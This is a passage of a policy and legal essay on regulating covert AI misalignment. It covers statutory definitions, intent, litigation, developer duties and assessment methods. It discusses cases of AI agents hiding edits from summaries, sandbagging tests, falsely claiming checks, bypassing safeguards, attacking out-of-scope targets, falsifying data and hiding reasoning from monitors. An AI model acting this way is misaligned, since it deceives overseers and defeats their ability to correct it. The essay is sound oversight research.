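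The Code is relevant to every serious case in the table only because its lists are so broad. They also include "lack of performance reliability", which applies to some extent to every model now on sale. Larkfield would have to consider the deleted log entry in its assessment, but a regulator could not conclude from the lists that the deletion put Larkfield in breach of a commitment.

### Whether the law needs the model to intend anything

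Laws on deception usually use the deceiver's state of mind to separate fraud from honest mistakes. Some researchers think a version of this can work for AI. In *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022), Hal Ashton argues that some offences, including forms of market manipulation, depend on why someone acted. Without a definition of intent that fits algorithms, nobody can instruct an algorithm to avoid these offences or establish that it committed one.

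Ashton adapts several kinds of intent from the common law, and each would apply to Larkfield's agent under different conditions. The agent had direct intent if its aim was to avoid review, and means-end intent if it avoided review as a step towards faster releases. Oblique intent covers side effects that an actor foresees as virtually certain, so it might apply if the agent wanted only a short summary but its own model of the situation predicted that this would mislead the engineer. Ulterior intent concerns a further goal, as when the agent leaves out the edit now so that it can make other unreviewed changes later. If a statute required "intent" without specifying a kind, a court would have to decide which kinds count.

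Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception more precisely in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Under their definition, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe a false proposition that it does not believe itself. They define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true. Roughly, it intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome by other means would remove its reason for acting as it does.

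Larkfield could test this by running the payments job 200 times with a reviewer who can reverse the agent's edits, and another 200 times with edits that nobody can reverse. Suppose the agent leaves the approval-rule edit out of 60 summaries when a reviewer could reverse it, and out of only 4 when nobody could. Avoiding reversal would then be a good explanation for most of the omissions. If the agent left the edit out of about 60 summaries in both cases, it would more likely just be omitting short edits.

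This is useful evidence, but it makes a poor legal trigger. The agent might recognise the experiment and change its behaviour, and experts for Larkfield and the state could disagree over whether the two sets of runs differed in any other way. Larkfield would also have to run the experiment to find out whether the law required it to investigate.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so rules that depend on intention may leave harm by AI unregulated. They propose that the law instead hold the people and companies behind these systems to objective standards such as reasonable care, or treat them as intending the foreseeable results of their actions. This approach suits a duty to assess risk, because that duty falls on Larkfield and not on its agent.

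Christopher Summerfield and colleagues doubt that the evidence supports talk of scheming at all. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers credited their animals with human abilities based on anecdotes and without a clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues think AI studies could repeat this mistake when they describe a model's outputs in terms of wanting or pretending and lack proper control conditions.

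A developer could use this critique in court. If a statute required "scheming", the developer's expert could argue that nobody has shown that any model schemes, and therefore that no incident can meet the definition.

There are some good replies to critics of the research. Ward's definitions depend on comparisons of behaviour and do not require anyone to believe that a machine has an inner life. The experiment with reversible and irreversible edits would supply the kind of control condition the critics want. Legislators also need less certainty to order an investigation than scientists need to announce a discovery. These replies justify looking for deception, but not making the duty to look depend on proof of a mental state.

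A statute can define covert misalignment by disposition, as the Code does, or by observable conduct, as LawAI proposes. A disposition can exist before the model does any damage, so a definition based on disposition can cover a hidden objective that researchers find early. But assessors have to infer a disposition from many observations, and it has no obvious date of discovery from which to count a reporting deadline. Almost every capable model will also sometimes mislead someone, so the statute would need to specify what rate is too high.

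Conduct is easier to date and prove. Larkfield can compare the agent's actions with its summary without settling whether it meant to mislead anyone. Some honest mistakes will meet the definition, but that seems acceptable if the immediate consequence is an assessment, since the assessment is meant to find out whether the conduct was a mistake. A sensible statute would therefore use conduct to identify events, use disposition for early warnings, and leave questions about intention to the assessor who has to choose a remedy.

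### Bad motive in the Anthropic litigation

Removing intention from a definition takes care, as a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department shows. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department, which the government now calls the Department of War, designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes.

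The older statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California set aside the designation under this law. She held that the definition did not cover good-faith enforcement of contractual restrictions, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The 2018 statute refers to "any person" and replaces "otherwise subvert" with "otherwise manipulate". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under that law.

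In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. The majority held that "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, quotes the majority's test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deceptive means.

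The two courts were interpreting different statutes, and the appeals court distinguished the older one as narrower, so they did not quite contradict each other. The appeals court's majority and Henderson disagreed directly over "manipulate". Their dispute was not about Anthropic's motives. According to LawAI, the majority had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble.

The legislative history does not settle whether "manipulate" requires malice. LawAI traces the word to a 2018 House bill that required "a malicious actor", which Congress changed to "any person" in the final law. Congress may have meant to drop the requirement of malice, or only to widen the class of people who could pose a risk. LawAI favours the second reading. It notes that the standard definition of information technology includes the "manipulation" of data, so if the word were read neutrally, every product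 the government buys would pose a supply chain risk. The government can point to a Senate report's statement that "motivations vary, but the effects are the same". LawAI replies that this sentence was about hostile actors.

The decision may not stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

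S. 2938 and SB 53 both use "subvert" without specifying whether it requires a bad motive. A judge who followed the majority's approach might ask only whether the model's behaviour undermined oversight, while one who followed Lin or Henderson might look for a motive, which would be hard to prove for a model. A drafter should state in the statute whether a bad motive is required.

The case also shows that a definition can cover too much when it doesn't require a bad motive and has no other limit. The majority read the definition to cover Anthropic's restrictions, even though Anthropic had disclosed them and negotiated over them for months. A definition of covert misalignment that ignores intention needs to require concealment, or it will also cover open refusals.

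### A model clause

The following clause defines events by conduct, requires concealment, and has a separate provision for hidden objectives.

> (1) A model engages in *covert conduct* if an output, record or test result gives a responsible person a false or incomplete account of what the model has done or can do, and an accurate account could reasonably have led that person to correct, restrict or stop the model. (2) A *responsible person* is anyone who develops, evaluates, operates or supervises the model. An account given to software that monitors the model for a responsible person counts as given to that person. (3) It does not matter whether the model intended to mislead, whether anyone believed the account, or whether the conduct took place in a test. Conduct is not covert if the person who received the account had told the model to mislead them. (4) Covert conduct is *serious* if it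 hides the weakening of a safeguard in actual use, or a capability that would have required stronger safeguards, even if no harm results. (5) A model shows signs of a *hidden objective* if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it tends towards a result that its developer did not intend and that it does not disclose, even if it has not acted on that tendency.

A statute could require developers to assess all covert conduct and any signs of a hidden objective, but require prompt reports only of serious conduct. The exception in paragraph 3 is deliberately narrow. It lets evaluators tell a model to deceive them as an exercise. It does not cover a developer that tells its model to mislead an outside evaluator, nor does it cover a customer who tells an agent to hide its actions from the developer's monitor.

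In the sandbagging case, the agent's test result gives a false account of what it can do, so the clause applies. The conduct is serious if a true score would have required stronger safeguards. Larkfield would not need to prove that the agent failed on purpose, but it would need some evidence that the agent can do better, perhaps from its performance on similar work elsewhere. The clause would also cover a low score caused by poor elicitation. "Covert" is a slightly inaccurate word for that case, but the regulator would have the same reason to want to know about the undetected capability.

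The deleted log entry counts if the error might have led Larkfield to correct or restrict the agent. It is serious only if it concealed a weakened safeguard or a dangerous capability. The clause excludes a typing error that nobody would have acted on, and so leaves out some of the trivial cases that S. 2938 would cover.

When the agent tells a customer's engineer that it ran checks it skipped, it deceives a responsible person, because she operates the agent. Larkfield's accurate records do not change that. The clause does not cover a chatbot that gives a member of the public false information about a product, since the lie is not about the chatbot's own actions or abilities, and consumer law can deal with it.

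Deception in an elicitation test triggers an assessment even if it did not fool the evaluators. It does not usually count as serious, because a simulated monitor is not a safeguard in actual use. A regulator that wanted urgent notice of these results could remove the actual-use requirement, but doing so would discourage the most thorough tests.

The clause does not cover an agent that openly refuses a job, because the agent has accurately reported what it did, but it would cover one that accepted the job and quietly did bad work. This distinction also gives developers a reason to reward open refusal in training, which OpenAI's faulty grading tool reportedly failed to do.

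The hidden objective triggers an assessment under paragraph 5 even though the agent has not acted on it. Whether there are "reasonable grounds" could be disputed, especially if the only evidence is a contested reading of the model's internal workings. But an assessment is a modest consequence if the alarm is false, and Larkfield would not have to wait until the agent removed a safeguard.

One version of the original incident at the payments firm is a harder case for the clause. In that version, the agent recorded its edit in the full change log but left it out of the summary. Strictly speaking, the agent hid nothing, but the clause would still treat this as serious covert conduct because an incomplete summary is enough under paragraph 1. A drafter could require the assessor to consider the summary and the log together, but then an agent could satisfy the law by burying an admission in a log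 of ten thousand lines. It is better to judge the summary on its own, because the engineer relied on it.

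## What developers can reasonably be required to do

A definition of covert conduct establishes what a developer must look for, but not how thoroughly it must look or what it must do before proceeding. From lightest to heaviest, a legislature can require a developer to publish its assessment method, carry out and document an assessment, meet a testing standard, show that risk is below a stated level, or obtain approval before training or release. The heavier duties don't always achieve more, because some require knowledge about the model that nobody has.

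### Five forms of duty

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their methods. Larkfield can do this knowing only its own procedures, and the work takes mostly staff time. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to National Law Review. Publication lets outsiders compare companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that three companies' policies all set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short. But a company that writes its own method can also weaken it. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. A developer can also nominally comply by publishing a commitment too vague to violate, such as a promise to test for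 deception "as appropriate".

A duty to assess requires a developer to know about its model as well as its procedures. A recent agreement between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, shows what such an assessment could contain. Apollo will examine four claims, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A statute could require every developer to address the same claims. Larkfield would need its grading records for the first and its logs from two months of internal use for the third. The work takes considerable staff time, as Apollo is assigning six people to it for four months.

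Larkfield could still technically comply by writing a long report that draws a reassuring conclusion from little evidence. OpenAI has proposed a partial remedy in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its September 2026 guidelines for its own training runs. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, a second member of staff must look for weaknesses in the safety argument and write a "dissent report", which the training team must answer.

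Under a testing standard, Larkfield knows in advance what it has to pass, so compliance is easy to plan and fairly easy to check. Somebody has to write the standard, though, and keep rewriting it. A failed test can be very useful. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. In an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done. A pass is less informative, because Larkfield could train its agent on tasks like those in the test until it passed, and an agent with a hidden objective might pass anyway.

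To show that risk is below a stated level, Larkfield has to put a number on it. If the limit were one unreported change to a safeguard in ten thousand tasks, Larkfield would need about 30,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the agent stayed below it. Even that assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of safety is "probably infeasible", though it thought a developer's argument should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Such a bound depends on so many assumptions that Larkfield could choose ones that give almost any number. The duty is more workable if the claim is about what the agent can do rather than what it aims to do. For example, Larkfield might show that the agent cannot change an approval rule without a person's consent, whatever its aims.

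Requiring approval is the most burdensome option, and requiring it before training is the oddest version because the model does not exist yet. Larkfield could submit evidence only about earlier models, its training plan and its containment. The main drawback is delay. Anthropic recently postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Approval becomes a formality if the agency has no basis for refusing, which is nearly the case under S. 2938.

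### How much care to demand

A duty can be easy or impossible to meet, depending on its legal standard. A standard of reasonable care requires what a sensible developer would do in the same position, given the likely harm and the cost of preventing it. Courts often start from what others in the industry do, which is a problem when the industry consists of a handful of companies.

Courts can require more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court thought the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them. By the same reasoning, Larkfield could not excuse a lack of monitoring by pointing to careless competitors. It would also have to explain why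 it did less than OpenAI, which now monitors all tool-using training runs and evaluations for its stronger models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring requires an estimated 20% on top of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A smaller company might persuade a court that this was too much, but it could hardly claim that nobody knew how to monitor models this way.

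"State of the art" is more demanding because it refers to the best available methods, whether or not most companies use them. Article 55 of the European AI Act applies this standard to model evaluations. The standard suits a fast-moving field because the duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without any change to the statute. But experts do not agree on the best way to find a hidden objective, and a single company may be keeping the best method secret. A regulator would need to publish guidance often so that the standard's meaning did not depend on which side's expert was defining it.

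"Best efforts" is a contract law term that obliges a party to try as hard as it reasonably can. A drafter loses little by leaving it out. American courts have had trouble distinguishing it from "reasonable efforts", and it focuses on how hard Larkfield tried, when a regulator would rather know whether its methods could have found hidden goals or deception.

A company that fails to meet a strict duty is in breach even if it was careful. Since no test can rule out a hidden objective, a careful developer could not tell whether it was complying with a strict duty never to release a model that has one. Strict duties work better for things the company controls, such as keeping logs, assessing a model before its staff use it, and disclosing every result. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to build its successors, according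 to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. A developer can obey that rule without knowing anything about the model's aims, and a regulator can check compliance by looking at the dates. But the rule is useful only if staff spend the waiting period studying the model.

Liability for harm is a separate matter because it requires a company to pay after damage occurs, rather than prove safety beforehand. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei would keep existing tort liability (the ordinary rules on compensation for harm) even for companies that meet the new safety rules. That seems right when compliance with those rules is such weak evidence of safety.

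The best combination is probably a strict duty for records and timing, a state-of-the-art duty for the search for hidden goals and deception, and a duty of reasonable care in deciding what to do with the results.

### Testing first for the ability to conceal

A hidden objective matters much less in a model that cannot keep up a deception under ordinary supervision, because the developer would probably catch the model acting on it. A staged duty would therefore require the developer to test first whether the model can sustain concealment, and to do the expensive work of assessing its propensities only if it can.

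In the first stage, evaluators may simply tell the model to deceive, which is a practical advantage. Larkfield could instruct its agent to hide a harmless edit in each of 100 long tasks while the company's usual monitors look for it. If the monitors catch 70, a single hidden edit has a 30% chance of escaping, but a plan that needed five would go entirely undetected only about once in 400 attempts, assuming the monitors' misses are independent. If the monitors never read approval rules, however, they would miss all five edits made to those rules. Larkfield therefore has to examine which edits escaped as well as how many, and repeat the test whenever it changes the agent or the monitors.

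If the agent appears to be a competent deceiver, Larkfield would have a heavier duty. It would have to review the training records, search its internal logs for concealed edits and test for deception in unrelated work. It would also have to plan its safeguards on the assumption that the agent might be hiding something.

Sandbagging could defeat the first stage, as it could any capability test. The law can reduce this problem by presuming that every model above a compute threshold is capable of concealment unless the developer produces good evidence otherwise, beyond a low test score. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, suggests basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A developer can calculate perplexity directly from the model's predictions, so it is probably harder to fake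 than performance on a task, although nobody has shown that it tracks skill at deception.

A staged duty may also save less work than it appears to. After OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra on safety research, a developer of a similar model would struggle to argue that its monitors would catch deliberate concealment. For the largest companies, the first stage would mostly confirm that they must complete the second. It would help developers of smaller models more, because a broad compute threshold might otherwise require them to do months of unnecessary work.

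### What companies already promise

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has come closest to a staged duty of this kind. The 2025 versions set warning levels for "instrumental reasoning", based on whether a model is aware enough of its situation and stealthy enough to undermine human control if the company adds no further safeguards. At the first level, the company proposed automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought. It called the approach exploratory and acknowledged that monitoring might not be enough for more capable models.

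OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets requirements in stages, but mostly for dangers other than hidden goals and deception. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release when a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and during development as well when it reaches "Critical". It lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards only as "research categories", which trigger no fixed safeguards and for which OpenAI is still developing tests.

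The September guidelines go further and would have OpenAI complete structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. The documentation covers the training data and graders, containment, and live monitoring. Each senior reviewer has a veto, and training stops automatically if staff do not respond to an urgent alert in time. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review between each stage from research to release, and says the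 company relies heavily on containment during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and published risk reports. The policy still ties safeguards to capability and risk thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A risk report is a documented assessment, the second of the five forms of duty, and this form suits a risk that no single test can measure. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has also begun to assess the risks of training and using models internally. But Anthropic judges its own evidence, and since the February rewrite it is less committed to stopping if the results are bad.

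Much of this practice goes beyond what the law requires and is probably unenforceable. OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow. That document covers internal use only "in some cases". OpenAI could probably abandon its dissent reports without breaching the Act, unless it had written them into that framework. A legislature could start by requiring the better voluntary practices, since at least one company already thinks they are feasible.

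### Incentives not to find anything

If Larkfield must conduct an assessment, and sometimes report to the state, when it discovers covert conduct by its AI systems, its safest course might be to avoid finding any. A statute should therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting covert conduct in training, internal use and release, whether or not they suspect any. It should also treat developers as knowing what those procedures would have revealed.

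That second rule works only if developers keep their logs, because nobody can determine what a monitor would have found in logs that no longer exist. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing records of its agents' activity in write-once form, which prevents later changes, and a statute could require the same for a fixed period. The regulator also has to avoid punishing companies for finding problems. If Larkfield reports nine concealed edits and a competitor reports none, Larkfield may just have better monitors.

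A developer may also remove the signs of a problem without removing the problem. If Larkfield trains its agent against the omissions it has caught, a clean result in the next test may mean only that the agent has learned which edits the checkers look for. A law cannot sensibly prohibit all such training, because correcting bad behaviour is part of making a model safe. OpenAI recommends penalising models that exploit their test environments, but hiding the chain of thought from automated graders so that training does not teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning.

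Larkfield should instead have to record what it trained against and keep a copy of the earlier model. It should then reassess the agent with at least one detection method it did not use in training. If the agent's reasoning has become harder to monitor, Larkfield should have to justify the change before proceeding. OpenAI has suggested that monitorability should be the main condition for passing its first proposed capability threshold, so it would presumably not object to measuring monitorability.

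The simplest way for a developer to avoid finding problems is to choose easy tests. Larkfield could run short tasks with obvious prohibitions, or try eight tests and report only the three that went well. A statute can require a developer to record its tests and its threshold for concern before it starts, and to disclose every test it ran, including any it abandoned. It can also require evidence that a test works, for example that it catches a model deliberately trained to conceal information. Another useful check, from OpenAI's guidelines, is to track how often a model recognises a test and block progress if the rate is too high. A developer could manipulate that figure too, by training the model not to mention its suspicions.

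David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, argues that the industry's problems lie deeper than specific rules or laws, in its culture. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that determined companies can game any rule. That is probably true, but a record of abandoned tests would at least make the gaming visible and give honest staff something to point to when managers want a quicker answer.

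### Four positions on mandates

Supporters of transparency argue that governments do not yet know enough to prescribe the right tests. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave society exposed. Disclosure offers a way out of this dilemma because it produces evidence for later laws and leaves companies free to improve their methods. They do not think regulation should end with SB 53. In 2025 Amodei also favoured a national transparency standard, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory testing, including for loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Transparency remains a good response to uncertainty about methods, but the law must also require developers to search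 for hidden objectives.

The California Government Operations Agency's November 2026 report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations, which include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. OpenAI provides one of the best arguments for state standards. It says that pausing training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A common minimum would stop companies from losing ground to less careful competitors.

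The California report also recommends that licensed outside bodies turn the state's standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This addresses the worry about entrenching bad tests, because the legislature would not have to write any. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as an adequate search for a hidden objective, and the recommendations have no force until the legislature acts on them.

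Federal testing would apply one set of rules to the whole country and give officials information that companies now keep to themselves. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI catastrophe, praises S. 2938 for targeting scheming and loss of control and for requiring disclosure before release, but regrets that the bill requires none before training or internal use. Amodei's proposal would require risk assessments before training and before internal use, and would let authorities block dangerous models. He compares the idea to aircraft inspection, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains. The comparison supports giving an agency the power to refuse approval, but an AI system, unlike an aircraft, may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

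Some opponents, including President Trump, think mandates would slow American companies while China caught up. Others distrust the regulator. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports two objections from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He says that Amodei doesn't explain how to control the officials who could stop a model, and that established companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He has some grounds for the second objection, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body to set safety standards. Revenue thresholds protect small companies at first, but a company that outgrew them would have to follow standards its largest competitors had helped to write.

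Another argument against mandates is that a model could pass a government test only because it recognised the test, and the pass would then reassure people wrongly. This is a serious objection to making approval depend on a test score. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to keep logs, maintain monitors and disclose every test, because none of these requires an official to declare the model safe.

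Some critics think all these proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under a ban, developers would not have to prove that such a system is safe, but officials would still have to decide which systems people can control. That decision is also harder when a model conceals its abilities.

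## How to carry out the assessment

Suppose the law now requires Larkfield to search its coding agent for covert conduct and signs of a hidden objective. Larkfield first writes down how the agent could cause harm, then tests whether the agent has the skills to do so, and then tests whether it tends to use them. Next, it estimates how often the agent recognised that it was being tested, examines the agent's reasoning and internal workings, and compares the results with the agent's behaviour in real use. Finally, it records what it did not test. A mistake at any step can make the agent look safer or more dangerous than it is, but a reviewer can find evidence of most mistakes.

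### Writing the harmful scenarios

Larkfield could write a scenario in which an agent with permission to edit release settings removes a human check, omits the edit from its summary, and later makes changes that nobody reviews. This identifies the access the agent needs, the skills it must have, the person it misleads and the harm that follows, whereas "the agent deceives its users" is too vague to test. Larkfield also needs scenarios in which it uses the agent internally, such as one where the agent weakens the software Larkfield will use to test the agent's successor.

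The European Code (Samwald et al.) leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers a useful way to divide them. It separates internal use from external use, reversible threats from irreversible ones, and pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The last distinction affects the choice of tests. A broad sample of tasks has a fair chance of catching a tendency that appears nearly everywhere, but it could easily miss one that appears only when the agent edits approval rules.

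Assessors can also base scenarios on real incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's tests and safeguards, includes two examples. OpenAI wrote one test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote the other after models had attacked real open-source software projects.

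Developers are tempted to write scenarios that fit the tests they already have. If every scenario in Larkfield's file matches an existing test and none concerns internal use, a reviewer should suspect that Larkfield wrote the scenarios to fit the tests.

### Testing the necessary skills

For the approval-rule scenario, the agent must be able to find the rule, change it without breaking the release, write a misleading summary and keep its reasoning from revealing what it is doing. Larkfield can instruct the agent to try each of these.

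Recent results suggest that the best models are quickly getting better at the last of these skills. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly and to hide that this was deliberate. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught almost all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. It also estimated that Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, up from under four minutes for Sol, though it warned that the figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. These results don't show that Astra hides its reasoning without being told to, and AISI did not test whether the model could evade monitors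 in practice.

A model may score low because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams to test whether evaluators can tell sandbagging models from harmless ones.

The first team prepared five models. It trained two of them to score at least ten percentage points lower on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The organisers could use the password to confirm that these models still had the ability. The other three were harmless, but the team gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the second team. The second team then had 160 person-hours to identify the models trained to underperform, using transcripts, prompting and readings of the models' internal activity.

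The investigators classified one model out of five correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers, so they would probably have done better by guessing. After another 80 hours, during which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

The investigators restored every sandbagging model's full performance by training it on a single correct answer from the test in question. Training on answers from other tests did not work. Training on an answer from the same test also sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

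Larkfield can therefore better estimate its agent's skill without deciding whether the agent sandbagged. It can train a copy of the agent on a few correct answers from each test and use the higher of the two scores. Taylor and colleagues cautiously recommend much the same. A model that underperforms because of a planted password may be easier to unlock than one that does so for reasons of its own. The exercise also covered only tests with clear right answers, and it had only one team of investigators, which is too few to establish a reliable success rate.

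A reviewer should look for both the trained copy's score and the ordinary score. If Larkfield only tried different prompts, a low score is weak evidence that the agent lacks the skill.

### Testing what the model tends to do

Larkfield must now stop instructing the agent to misbehave. It can put the agent in an artificial situation where breaking a rule would help, place it in a simulated workplace, or replay tasks from real use. Artificial situations produce more misconduct to study, while replays give a better idea of how often it would happen in real use.

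OpenAI used all three approaches for Astra. In the first three tests below, the models ran at their highest reasoning setting. The rates for office work come from runs without OpenAI's usual instructions about when to ask a user for approval.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a safety reviewer's refusal of a command | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
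| Attacks a planted, out-of-scope target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Receives a flag for serious misconduct in a replayed coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The rates differ so much between rows because, for most of the tests, OpenAI chose situations likely to cause trouble. The 19% figure is therefore not the chance that Astra will ignore a warning at work. The comparison between the two models is more informative, but improving on a predecessor is a fairly weak standard when earlier OpenAI models had attacked another company.

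Larkfield could copy OpenAI's replay. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had the new model produce that turn. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misconduct, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, a safeguard blocked Astra from releasing unreviewed code, so the model rewrote the release script to allow an exception. Larkfield's agent did something very similar at the payments firm, although OpenAI's description does not mention whether Astra told the user.

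Anthropic relies mainly on a large collection of simulated situations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), its automated behavioural audit covers thousands of scenarios, and Opus 5.5 achieved the best results of any model so far. Anthropic recently extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. The audit of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, consisted of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of that model's system card. An audit with about two sessions per scenario is good at finding unexpected kinds of misconduct but poor at measuring how often each occurs.

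Small changes in the wording of a test's instructions can greatly change its results. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra carried out the unwanted attacks in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI also found that Astra frequently considered the limits of its task in its reasoning and often went beyond them anyway, which suggests that the attacks were not mostly due to Astra misunderstanding what it was allowed to do.

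Apollo Research found a similar effect in a simulated research project on AI welfare. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs. Larkfield might therefore miss the behaviour if it tested only with clear prohibitions, which its customers will not always write.

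A reviewer should ask for the complete instructions behind each result, including any the developer wrote once for all tests, and check that none of them pushes the agent towards misconduct. The reviewer should also check whether Larkfield built the test before or after it finished training the agent, because the agent may have practised on similar tasks. OpenAI built the first two tests in the table after Astra's training had ended, which makes those results more convincing than most.

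### Estimating how often the model recognises a test

The simplest method is to search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning contained such remarks in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Astra's rate was much higher in Apollo's more artificial tests, at 41.1% on one reasoning setting and 50.6% on the highest. Apollo therefore thought that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

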